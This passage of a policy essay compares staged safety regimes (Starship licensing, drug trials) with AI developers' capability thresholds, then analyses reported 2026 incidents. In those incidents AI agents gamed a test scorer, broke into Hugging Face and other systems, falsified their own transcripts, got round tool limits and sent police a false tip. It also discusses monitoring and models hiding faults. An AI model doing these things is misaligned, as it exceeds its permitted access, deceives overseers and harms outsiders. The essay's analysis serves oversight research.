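This puts the whole burden of proof on anyone who wants to build the organism, and it does so before a laboratory, a grant programme or a career depends on the answer. The bird flu researchers had already made their viruses when the public argument began. Society would also lose less by giving up mirror bacteria than by giving up flu research. Most of the expected benefits come from individual mirror molecules, which could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Chemists can make many of these molecules without a living mirror cell. An objection-first rule also still allows researchers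 to gather some of the evidence about the danger safely, for example by testing how immune cells respond to mirror molecules, which can't reproduce.

Critics doubt that the danger is as great as the scientists suggested. Mirror bacteria might starve because much of the available food has the wrong handedness, and immune systems might recognise them by other means. Researchers could not answer every such question without making the organism, so the demand for compelling evidence could amount to a permanent ban. Supporters can accept a ban because they see few benefits that only a mirror organism could provide.

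Chemists have a more practical objection. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror molecules at Westlake University in China, has argued that useful research shouldn't be restricted over an organism that is still far off. The hard cases are intermediate steps such as making a mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins. It would help chemists make mirror drugs, but a mirror cell would also need one. Scientists who agree that nobody should make a mirror cell can still disagree about how many of the earlier steps to allow. They debated this at several meetings in 2025, including one at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the original conference. The US National Academies also began a review of mirror life that year.

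The July 2026 policy counts the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, so US agencies may not fund it. 虎嗅网 reports that no government has yet outlawed creating them and that scientists remain divided over a ban at this stage. The policy names only the finished organism, so a chemist who wants federal money for a mirror ribosome will have to ask the agencies whether the prohibition covers it.

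## The case for iterating inside limits justified beforehand

The flu researchers and their critics fought over how likely a virus was to escape because an escape could have killed people on every continent. When engineers can show that a failure will stay within a known boundary, they can use a **staged approach**, in which they must justify a limit beforehand, may then iterate inside it, and widen it as evidence accumulates. The burden of proof rises with the possible harm. A rocket company may test a valve over an empty ocean with fairly weak evidence that the valve works, but it needs strong evidence before flying the same valve over a city.

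The *B*/(*B* + *L*) rule explains why this is reasonable. Suppose a successful test would earn a company $100 million in value, and a failure would destroy a $100 million rocket. The test is worthwhile if the chance of failure is below 50 percent. If a failure could also drop debris on a town, for a total loss of $10 billion, the chance has to be below about 1 percent. The company could spend years making the rocket that reliable, or it could launch from an empty coast, where the threshold is 50 percent again. Wildavsky's argument for trial and error worked only if the harm had a known upper limit, and a staged approach makes the developer responsible for establishing one.

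The developer also has something easier to prove. Showing that a new rocket's failure won't hurt anyone mainly requires knowing how far the pieces could travel and who will be there, while showing that the rocket will work requires evidence about thousands of parts that have never flown together. But much of this advantage disappears if the boundary relies on untested equipment.

### What a launch company has to show

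SpaceX's Starship, at about 120 metres tall, is the largest rocket ever flown. SpaceX builds prototypes quickly and expects to lose many of them. Under its Part 450 regulations, the FAA, which licenses commercial launches, requires SpaceX to show before each launch that the risk to the public is below set limits, but it doesn't require the prototype to work.

The collective limit in eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, the government's online text of the rule, is an expected 0.0001 casualties per launch, where a casualty is a death or a serious injury. To calculate the expected number, engineers list the ways the flight could fail, multiply the probability *p* of each by the average number of casualties *c* it would cause, and add up the results:

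*E* = *p*₁*c*₁ + *p*₂*c*₂ + …

Suppose a prototype has a 50 percent chance of exploding, but the coast is so empty that an explosion would cause only 0.0001 casualties on average. The expected number of casualties is 0.00005, half the limit, so the company may launch. A mature rocket that fails once in 1,000 flights, but causes an average of one casualty per failure, has an expected number of 0.001. That is ten times the limit, so the company may not launch it.

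Under a second limit, no member of the public may face more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty in a launch. Without this rule, a company could impose a risk of 1 in 10,000 on a single person living beside the pad and still meet the collective limit. Both limits apply to each launch, so the total risk grows with the number of launches. In May 2025 the FAA approved up to 25 Starship launches a year from Texas. If each only just met the collective limit, SpaceX would cause a casualty about once in 400 years.

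A rare disaster may add little to the average number of casualties, so Part 450 adds a test that assumes the failure has already happened. If some foreseeable failure would cause more than 0.01 casualties on average, a company that relies on aborting the flight needs a highly reliable flight safety system, the equipment that destroys a rocket when it strays. Between 0.001 and 0.01, a less demanding system is enough. At 0.001 or below, the company can meet this test without one. A company can also try to persuade the FAA that the rocket has already demonstrated enough reliability, but a prototype can't have done so. FAA guidance describes one acceptable way to calculate these figures and lets companies propose others that are equally safe.

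Part 450 also requires each company to appoint a safety official with access to the mission director, who gives final approval for a launch and must make sure that all of the official's concerns are addressed. After a flight, the company must compare the data with the assumptions in its safety analysis and resolve any inconsistency before the next flight. It must also deal with any anomaly that matters to public safety. An engineer's worry that the heat shield will fail over the Indian Ocean can stay unresolved if the failure would hurt nobody. The regulations therefore require objection-first practice where the public is at risk and let SpaceX follow builder practice elsewhere.

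### Starship's flights

The first flight with both stages took off on April 20, 2023. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had put its chance of reaching orbit at about 50 percent. Several engines failed, the rocket began to tumble, and it broke up about four minutes after launch, injuring no one.

However, two of the company's safety assumptions turned out to be wrong. SpaceX had launched without a water system or a trench to absorb the exhaust, because it judged from an engine test at about half thrust that the concrete under the pad would survive one launch. The engines dug a crater and threw chunks of concrete across the surrounding area, and the US Fish and Wildlife Service found pulverised concrete up to 6.5 miles away. The flight safety system also worked badly, because the rocket held together for about 40 seconds after the explosives fired. The delay did no harm over the sea, but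 it could have mattered a great deal if the rocket had been heading for a town. The public was protected mostly by its distance from the rocket, which didn't depend on anything aboard.

The FAA grounded Starship until SpaceX had investigated the mishap under the agency's supervision. The FAA closed the investigation in September with a list of 63 corrective actions, including redesigning the pad, preventing leaks and fires, testing the flight safety system further, and controlling design changes more tightly. SpaceX had to complete the actions that affected public safety and get a modified licence before it could fly again, which it did in November. As at Boeing, the company that would gain most from a quick answer did most of the investigating, but here the regulator had stopped the flights first.

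The next flights show how a limit can widen. In June 2024, the booster simulated a tower catch by slowing to a near hover over the Gulf of Mexico, then dropped into the water. The FAA let SpaceX attempt a catch at the real tower only after this rehearsal, and the attempt succeeded in October. Even then, the booster was programmed to default to the safer outcome, a landing at sea, unless its own checks and the tower's were satisfactory and the flight director sent a command to return. On the following flight, in November, a check at the tower failed and the booster landed in the water.

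The FAA also agreed in advance that some failures would not require an investigation. Before the June 2024 flight, it exempted three ways the upper stage could be lost during its return, including heat shield failure, because the flight was partly meant to test whether they would happen.

By the end of 2025, Starship had flown 11 times without a known death or serious injury to a member of the public. That is reassuring, but showing a rate below 1 casualty per 10,000 flights from the flight record alone would take about 30,000 flights without a casualty. Confidence that Starship meets the limit therefore depends on SpaceX's calculations and the FAA's ability to check them.

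### Where the limit was disputed

SpaceX has not always accepted the limit. In December 2020, it asked the FAA to let it exceed the permitted public risk for a test of an early Starship prototype. The risk was that, in some weather, an explosion could break windows far away. The FAA refused, and SpaceX launched anyway without showing that the risk was acceptable. The rocket exploded on landing and injured nobody. The FAA stopped further tests that could affect public safety until SpaceX had investigated its decision to launch, but didn't fine the company.

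The sharpest disputes have been about aircraft. Part 450 excludes people in aircraft from the collective limit and protects them by closing airspace. The company must define hazard areas large enough that the chance of dangerous debris hitting an aircraft is no more than one in a million. On January 16, 2025, Starship's upper stage broke up near the Turks and Caicos Islands. Air traffic controllers had to clear more airspace while debris was falling, and some aircraft ran low on fuel while holding or diverting. The Wall Street Journal, using FAA records, later reported that three aircraft carrying about 450 people had declared fuel emergencies and then flown through the closed zone. All three landed safely.

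The FAA let Starship fly again on March 6, while the investigation of the January failure was still open, because it had concluded that SpaceX met the safety requirements. The upper stage failed again, from a different cause according to SpaceX, and the debris disrupted about 240 airline flights. Before the next launch, the FAA required an updated analysis. The aircraft hazard area was lengthened from 885 to 1,600 nautical miles, and SpaceX had to launch outside peak hours. The British government, which is responsible for several Caribbean territories under the flight path, still objected to the plan.

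Both sides could appeal to safety, but they disagreed partly about who should bear the burden. A larger closed area protects aircraft by delaying them, and the casualty limits don't count delays or damage to wildlife. Environmental groups sued the FAA over the wildlife damage in 2023 and lost in 2025. SpaceX has complained that licensing takes longer than building the rocket.

The numerical limit has also changed. An older text of the Code of Federal Regulations allowed 0.00003 expected casualties from each type of hazard, such as debris or toxic gas. By 2019, according to the copy at LegalFix, the rule allowed 0.0001 from all hazards together. With three types of hazard, the total barely changed, but a rocket whose danger came almost entirely from debris could now pose more than three times as much risk. In August 2025 President Trump ordered the Transportation Department to amend or rescind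 parts of the licensing rules to speed up launches. A year later, eCFR still listed the same limits. A regulator can loosen a limit too, but it doesn't sell launches and has to propose most such changes publicly.

### How a drug earns its next trial

Drug developers test in stages because they can't learn everything about a medicine without giving it to people. Before the first human dose in the United States, a company must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from laboratory and animal studies, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. To set that first dose, the company typically takes the highest dose that did no harm in animals, converts it to a human equivalent, and divides by at least ten. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and the volunteers must consent.

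Phase 1 drug trials usually test safety in 20 to 80 people. If the results are good enough, phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 measures benefits and less common harms in several hundred to several thousand. By the FDA's estimates, about 70 percent of drugs move on from phase 1, a third from phase 2 and at most 30 percent from phase 3. The default also changes as more people are exposed. A first trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects, but the company can't sell the drug until the FDA approves it.

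Even a carefully calculated first dose can be too high. In London in 2006, six volunteers received an antibody called TGN1412 at one five-hundredth of the dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six suffered organ failure, though all survived. The animal tests missed the danger because the relevant immune cells in the monkeys lacked the molecule that the drug acted on. The doctors also dosed the volunteers about ten minutes apart, before the first had time to react. Starting with a small trial limited the harm to six people, but waiting after the first dose would probably have limited it to one. European guidelines now recommend that researchers treat one person and wait before treating others.

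### If-then commitments for AI

The AI version is the **if-then commitment**. A developer promises that if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, called a **capability threshold**, the developer will have stated safeguards in place or hold the model back. Below that threshold, the developer can train, release and correct models much as a software company would. METR, the research group behind the study of programmers described earlier, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with published policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development.

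Nobody can calculate the expected casualties from a model as SpaceX does for a launch. The thresholds describe what a model could help people do, and the policies then require an argument that the safeguards are good enough. The policies of the three leading Western developers differ mostly in who has to be convinced and by what:

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
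|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a threshold | Significant help to someone with a basic technical background in making a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophe | Meaningful help to a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Help to people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| Safeguards | Filters on requests and answers, vetted access, tests for ways round the filters, protection against theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release; at the higher "Critical" level, during development too | Security and deployment measures matched to the threshold |
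| Main evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable |
| Final decision | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Management, advised by an internal safety group | An internal governance body |

All three companies make the final decision themselves. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026) objects that each company writes its thresholds, runs the tests, grades its own compliance and can revise the policy at will. It also credits the companies with a written standard that outsiders can compare with their conduct, and notes that Anthropic did turn on heavier safeguards for a model in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a threshold. Some laws, such as California's Senate Bill 53, now require large developers to publish a framework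 and comply with it, but the developers still write it themselves.

The companies also differ in how they respond to rivals' safeguards. OpenAI may relax a requirement if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk doesn't increase, according to The Decoder. OpenAI has said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

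Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nearly reverses OpenAI's default. For its most capable models, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with comparable models can make strong safety arguments, it promises to match their overall precautions, delaying if necessary. When the evidence about competitors is inconclusive, neither promise applies and Anthropic is free to proceed, whereas OpenAI's strict requirement would stay in force. Any Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals does need approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company.

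The clause about rivals was a more important concession in OpenAI's 2025 revision than the new rule allowing the release of "high" risk models with safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported the revision as a loosening because the company had previously refused to release any model above "medium" risk. The change was smaller than that suggests, because the earlier policy measured risk after safeguards, so a dangerous model with good enough safeguards could already qualify for release.

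OpenAI's higher threshold had its first real test in 2026. In August, the company had early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites this evidence and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as reasons for stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs and that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as the model neared the threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had crossed the threshold. With the right tools, the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

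The threshold therefore led to costly safeguards and a public admission, which counts in the policy's favour. But when a company rewrites its rules as a model approaches them, people may suspect it of fitting the rules to the model. OpenAI has relaxed some demands, but it has also proposed a new one. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later that month, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This requirement would apply well before release, and even before internal deployment, which limits on release don't cover.

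### One threshold through successive versions

Critics say that companies move their limits as their models approach them. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good test of this claim, because the company has published each version of its policy with a list of changes. The threshold matters because AI that improves AI could bring every other danger before anyone could prepare for it.

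| Version | What counted |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | No separate threshold for AI research; one for models that could copy themselves and adapt |
| October 2024 | Models that could significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
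| April 2026 | The same doubling, with a clarification that it applied to AI capabilities and not to researchers' productivity |
| July 2026 | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling plausibly due to automation that seems likely to lead to still faster progress |

After the first change, a model's ability to copy itself no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, didn't justify them. Anthropic also stopped naming the tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often, and asked instead for an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This made the policy more flexible but harder for an outsider to check. In the same review, Anthropic (2026) recorded that it had finished one round of tests three days late and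 had left some basic techniques out of others. It judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff wouldn't rush them.

The most revealing change came in February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its whole policy and dropped the entry-level research threshold. Two weeks earlier, on February 10, it had found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgements than it would like. An AI that could do a junior researcher's job would have crossed the old threshold, but by July substitution counted only if models could replace the entire research staff.

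The critics are right that this limit moved as models approached it, but the move gave Anthropic little new freedom. Crossing the old threshold required a written case about the model's misalignment risks, and the company had already promised similar reports for all its stronger models. Anthropic gained more freedom by changing what crossing a threshold commits it to. Under earlier versions of the policy, it committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. The new policy separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, the recommendations include security strong enough to stop very well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan includes ambitious security research, records of all critical development work and systematic tests of its models, but it doesn't promise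 that level of security.

Anthropic gives two main reasons. First, if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. Second, it found that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid, since nobody knows in detail which ones will work. The second reason is persuasive on its own terms. The first explains why a company might drop a promise that puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but accepting that reason removes much of the promise's value, because a company hardly needs to commit to safeguards that don't disadvantage it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, judges it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company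 won't follow, but raises the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The new Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine, including failures. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, points out that the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters were the safeguard that justified the limit, and like the slow explosives on Starship, they had not worked as their owners believed.

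On automated research, the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. With a figure so close to two, the wording of the definition matters a great deal. Anthropic had revised it on July 8 to specify that a constant or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasoned that the threshold should capture the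 start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace doesn't show.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether that clarification was fair or just convenient. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could help other developers move faster.

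On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold after all. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, since it said much of the evidence lags behind the research. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest criticism, that a company keeps moving the line so that it never has to cross it. But crossing the line did not automatically stop anything. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications, and its binding promise to delay depended on what it knew about its competitors. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could catch up, which the policy leaves it free to do at any time.

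## Would the first serious AI failure be small enough to learn from?

Testing in stages assumes that people can try again after an early failure. That assumption was in doubt in July 1945, when the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, prepared to test one. One of them, Edward Teller, had pointed out that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If this released enough energy to fuse the nitrogen around it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, reportedly thought that even a slight chance of this was reason to stop work on the bomb.

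The physicists couldn't explode a bomb to find out, so they calculated. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report numbered LA-602 and dated August 1946, a year after the test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar. Fusion can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The gain would come from nitrogen nuclei fusing. The main loss would come from hot electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent. The report compares the two in a safety factor:

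*S* = energy lost per second ÷ energy gained per second

If *S* is greater than 1, the reaction dies out.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. They assumed, for instance, that two nuclei would fuse whenever they came into contact. Even then, *S* stayed above 1 at every temperature, though it fell as the air got hotter, to about 1.6 at a little over 100 billion degrees.

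No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature. The reaction would have needed a hot sphere of air about 57 metres in radius, and heating it would have taken the complete fission of more than a million kilograms of fuel. The bomb in the 1945 test contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

LA-602 gives no probability of disaster, though some accounts put the odds at three in a million. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller conceded that the air might burn in some less simple way, and wanted further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945, Teller told the physicist Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, was more confident. Discover's *The Fear of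 Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview with Bethe as evidence that physicists had ruled out the danger before the test, when Fermi was jokingly taking bets on it.

The bomb physicists' calculation answered an objection much more strongly than Fouchier's estimate for his flu laboratory did. Fouchier multiplied several favourable guesses together, whereas the physicists used unfavourable guesses and still found a margin of safety. They could do this because they understood the forces between nuclei well. AI developers have no comparable theory of what a new model will do, so a developer that proceeds with objections unanswered is relying on people being able to learn from its first serious failure.

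### What learning from a failure requires

Trial and error works only if people survive the failure, somebody who can act on it notices it, investigators understand why it happened, and the developer corrects the cause before a larger trial. A web company can often meet the last condition within minutes by rolling back its software. Boeing failed to meet it with the 737 MAX. Investigators suspected the MCAS flight-control software soon after the Lion Air crash, but a second aircraft crashed before Boeing had corrected it.

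These conditions can be checked against two sets of AI failures from 2026. The larger set involved AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It meant to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. It left off many of the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do.

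METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the test. They worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while others refused.

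The agents gained nothing by this. Within hours they had found a way to produce answers the scorer would accept, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

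On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed further, milder cases. Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached restricted data and evaded limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) recounts that the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and told the police it might have seen somebody matching the description, although the page contained no description. The model's instructions prohibited purchases and new accounts, among other things, but didn't mention forms.

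### Have the failures been survivable?

The failures so far have been small enough to learn from. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents took limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face and gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had minimal impact. The false tip went into a spam folder and never reached a detective.

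Gradualists expect AI to improve and to fail in steps, and the failures also arrived in roughly the order they would predict. OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack partly to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. About ten years earlier, researchers had seen a simple version in a boat-racing game, where the AI kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. Later models looked up answers on public websites. The agents of 2026 did something far worse when they attacked another company, but by then researchers had known about the underlying fault for a decade and had seen it only in harmless forms.

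Unlike the bomb physicists, who had a limit derived from physics, AI developers have only this short record of survivable accidents, which can't show how bad the next failure could be. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* says that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Suppose there have been 60 and none was catastrophic. By the 3/*n* rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, as many as 5 percent of such incidents could still be catastrophic, and even that limit assumes that future models will resemble past ones. The record is also biased, because nobody would survive to record a failure that killed everyone.

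### How long it took to notice

The second condition has held much less well.

| Failure | When it happened | When it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet without permission | May 26 | One team saw instances in late May; a wide investigation began on July 19 |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on July 16; OpenAI connected it to its agents on July 20 |
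| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | August |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends police a false tip | July 18 | Anthropic told the police on October 7 |

At OpenAI, the people who first noticed the problem couldn't have stopped the tests. When the agents overloaded an internal service on July 4, the security team repaired it and let testing resume. The leaders handling the repair didn't know what another team had seen in May. Knight Capital's staff had also received warnings that nobody acted on.

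OpenAI already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is probably optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it knew about this incident to improve how well the software catches this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's first search also missed a batch of tests that had internet access. The company's report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search relied on an AI agent to go through the records quickly. Staff found the batch, which included the January break-in, in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This search found no other case as serious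 as the four Anthropic already knew about.

The Philadelphia police first heard of the false tip 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their reminder that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families". The delay hurt nobody, but a company that takes 81 days to find and report a harmless failure could take as long with a harmful one.

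### What investigators could work out

The investigators did well at explaining the agents' behaviour. OpenAI found that its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. Agents with no honest way to succeed and no habit of stopping tried riskier and riskier things. OpenAI also found that agents accepted goals from one another too readily. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then ran it when another agent told it to.

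Anthropic gave a similar explanation for most of its October cases. It called the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works round a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Because two companies that train their models separately gave much the same explanation, the lesson is more likely to apply to other models too.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack still had serious limits. Two METR staff and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI tools, which METR says are often unreliable. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, though only in small tests that were easy to spot.

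OpenAI also limited what the outsiders could examine. The redactions removed nothing that METR considered important to its conclusions, but Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title lists questions the investigation did not cover, including the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs. Aviation accident investigators would expect to examine both. METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents routinely and submit the worst to a deeper inquiry into their causes.

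### What the companies changed

OpenAI's first correction failed because no one yet knew that the company's own agents were working together to get around its controls. In early July, the security team closed one of the routes the agents had used, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the agents' messages. By July 8 the agents had found another way to communicate.

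The company's response after July 19 was much broader. It locked away the model mainly responsible, paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and moved staff to security and alignment work. It isolated its test environments more strictly and now monitors the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or testing. It is also training models to stop or ask when a task is impossible.

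OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. When the monitoring software raises one, the staff on duty are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Before the attack, tests continued unless somebody recognised a danger.

Anthropic similarly turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, as Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) also reports. The drawback is that tests without internet access reveal less about how a model will behave with it. The company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. After the summer's break-ins, it had already built software that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts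 a person, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) adds that Anthropic reassigned some teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their normal work.

An outside tester changed its practice too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer provides internet access by default.

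These corrections were substantial and went beyond patching the particular flaws, but they didn't prevent a recurrence. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that OpenAI disclosed another escape in late September and paused training for the second time in three months. A gradualist could fairly say that the company caught the second failure and stopped again, and that learning usually involves such repeated failures and corrections. A critic could reply that OpenAI had just made its largest effort to prevent an escape and still had one within weeks.

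### A fault that hides itself

Critics of trial and error argue that even a better record than the one so far would be little evidence about the failure that matters most. One reason is that a more capable system may conceal its faults by behaving better when it is inspected, which a car with bad brakes doesn't do. The developer would then see a series of successful trials and give the model more power, and the first visible failure would come when the model no longer needed to hide its faults.

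The Hugging Face attack gives this premise some support. Agents worked hard to alter the records of their own actions. But they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and Greenblatt says they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

Gradualists answer that deception is a skill, so clumsy attempts should appear before good ones. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) relied on a similar judgement. The company had seen Claude Mythos Preview take some misaligned actions but did not believe the model could deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence about it. An earlier Anthropic risk report cited Claude Opus 4.6's continuity with past models as evidence against hidden deception.

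This is a reasonable argument about a single step from one model to the next, but it weakens as attempts at deception improve. Suppose monitors catch 90 percent of clumsy deceptions and 10 percent of skilled ones. If the two kinds were equally common, nine in ten of the deceptions caught would be clumsy, and people would wrongly conclude from the record that models were still bad at deception. Anthropic also made both judgements before it learned that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into an outside system in January. That incident involved no known deception, but it shows that the company's evidence about the model was incomplete.

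### Whether small failures resemble the large one

Critics also doubt that lessons from weak systems will apply to strong ones, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares claim that engineers would have to succeed on the first attempt. OpenAI itself warns that "Future incidents may not resemble this one".

Gradualists reply that later failures will differ in their details but have the same causes. A developer that teaches its models to stop when a task is impossible removes a reason for many kinds of attack, including some that nobody has imagined. Strict isolation and constant monitoring also depend little on what the model is trying to do. OpenAI says its priority is to develop general techniques like these.

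The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, which is a familiar motive, but their cooperation was new. Hundreds of them divided the work and took risks for the group, and some deliberately jeopardised their own tasks to gather information for others. A company that had tested each agent alone would have learned about the cheating but not about the cooperation that made it dangerous.

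The attack also weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people won't give an unreliable system enough access to do much damage. OpenAI hadn't connected these agents to Hugging Face or given them control of its research cluster. The agents gained that access themselves during a test of their capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that better security would have contained the agents, and that such defences are what they mean by resilience. That may be right, but safety would then depend on those defences rather than on people's reluctance to trust the system.

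### A jump between trials

Even a well-understood failure is of limited use if the next model is far more capable than the last. Gioino describes a September 28 paper warning that AI could soon speed up its own development. The lead author is Alan Chan of GovAI, and his co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

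The faster AI improves, the further it advances before a developer notices and corrects a fault. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission 54 days before the company began its wide investigation. If progress were twice as fast, the same delay would allow 108 days' worth of progress at the original rate, and if it were ten times as fast, about a year and a half's worth.

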